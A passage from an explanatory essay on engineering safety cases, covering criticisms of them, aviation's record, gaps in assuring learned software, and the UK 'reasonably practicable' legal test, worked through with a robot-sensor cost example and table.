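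They note that money spent on a safety case may come out of the budget for other safety work. Some engineers think the money would be better spent on detailed rules for each industry. Leveson has argued that safety cases could even do harm, because people who set out to show that a system is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't. To counter this, Bloomfield and Rushby propose writing doubts into the safety case itself, so that the people writing it must answer each doubt or openly accept the remaining risk.

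Commercial aviation's record offers some indirect support for careful assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its specified safety requirements. The failures that did occur came from mistakes in the requirements or the analysis behind them, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. But aviation also has trained crews and thorough accident investigations, so we can't tell from its record how much the safety case contributed.

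Habli and colleagues think the useful comparison is between safety cases and other ways of spending the same money. A controlled trial would be difficult because few companies would pay to assure the same system twice. The gaps in knowledge are wider for learned software. Paterson and colleagues say researchers have yet to establish how to choose precise safety measures, justify the training data from a safety perspective, and check that the evidence remains valid throughout a system's life.

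This uncertainty supports Krueger's argument that assurance may remain costly even when the safer machine also performs better. A company that doesn't count what it spends on assurance can easily conclude, mistakenly, that safety added no cost.

### When a safety measure is hard to refuse

British law gives employers a reason to care whether a safety measure reduces efficiency. They must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test is deliberately weighted towards safety, so an employer can't refuse a measure just because it costs slightly more than the harm it would prevent. The courts explained the test in a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed.

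Suppose a faster sensor for a robot arm costs £30,000 and lasts ten years. It reduces the risk of a death from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 50,000, so over ten years it prevents 0.0008 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £1,600. The law sets no fixed ratio for gross disproportion, but suppose a cost is grossly disproportionate once it exceeds ten times the benefit, or £16,000 here. The factory could then reasonably refuse to buy the sensor.

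Now suppose that the sensor also lets the arm work faster, as in the earlier example of a smaller safety margin.

| Saving from faster work | Net cost over ten years | Could the factory refuse because of cost? |
|---|---|---|
| None | £30,000 | Yes |
| £1,500 a year | £15,000 | No |
| £4,000 a year | −£10,000 | No |

A saving of £1,500 a year is enough to make the sensor compulsory, even though it doesn't cover the sensor's full cost, because it brings the net cost below the limit. A saving of £4,000 a year leaves no net cost to weigh against the risk.

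The factory could still dispute the figures by showing that the sensor had worked only in a laboratory, or that reassessing an approved robot cell would use up the saving. The cost of assurance can therefore determine whether the law requires a measure. But a company that has advertised its sensor as safer and cheaper would find it hard to explain why it had not fitted the sensor to similar robots in its own factories.
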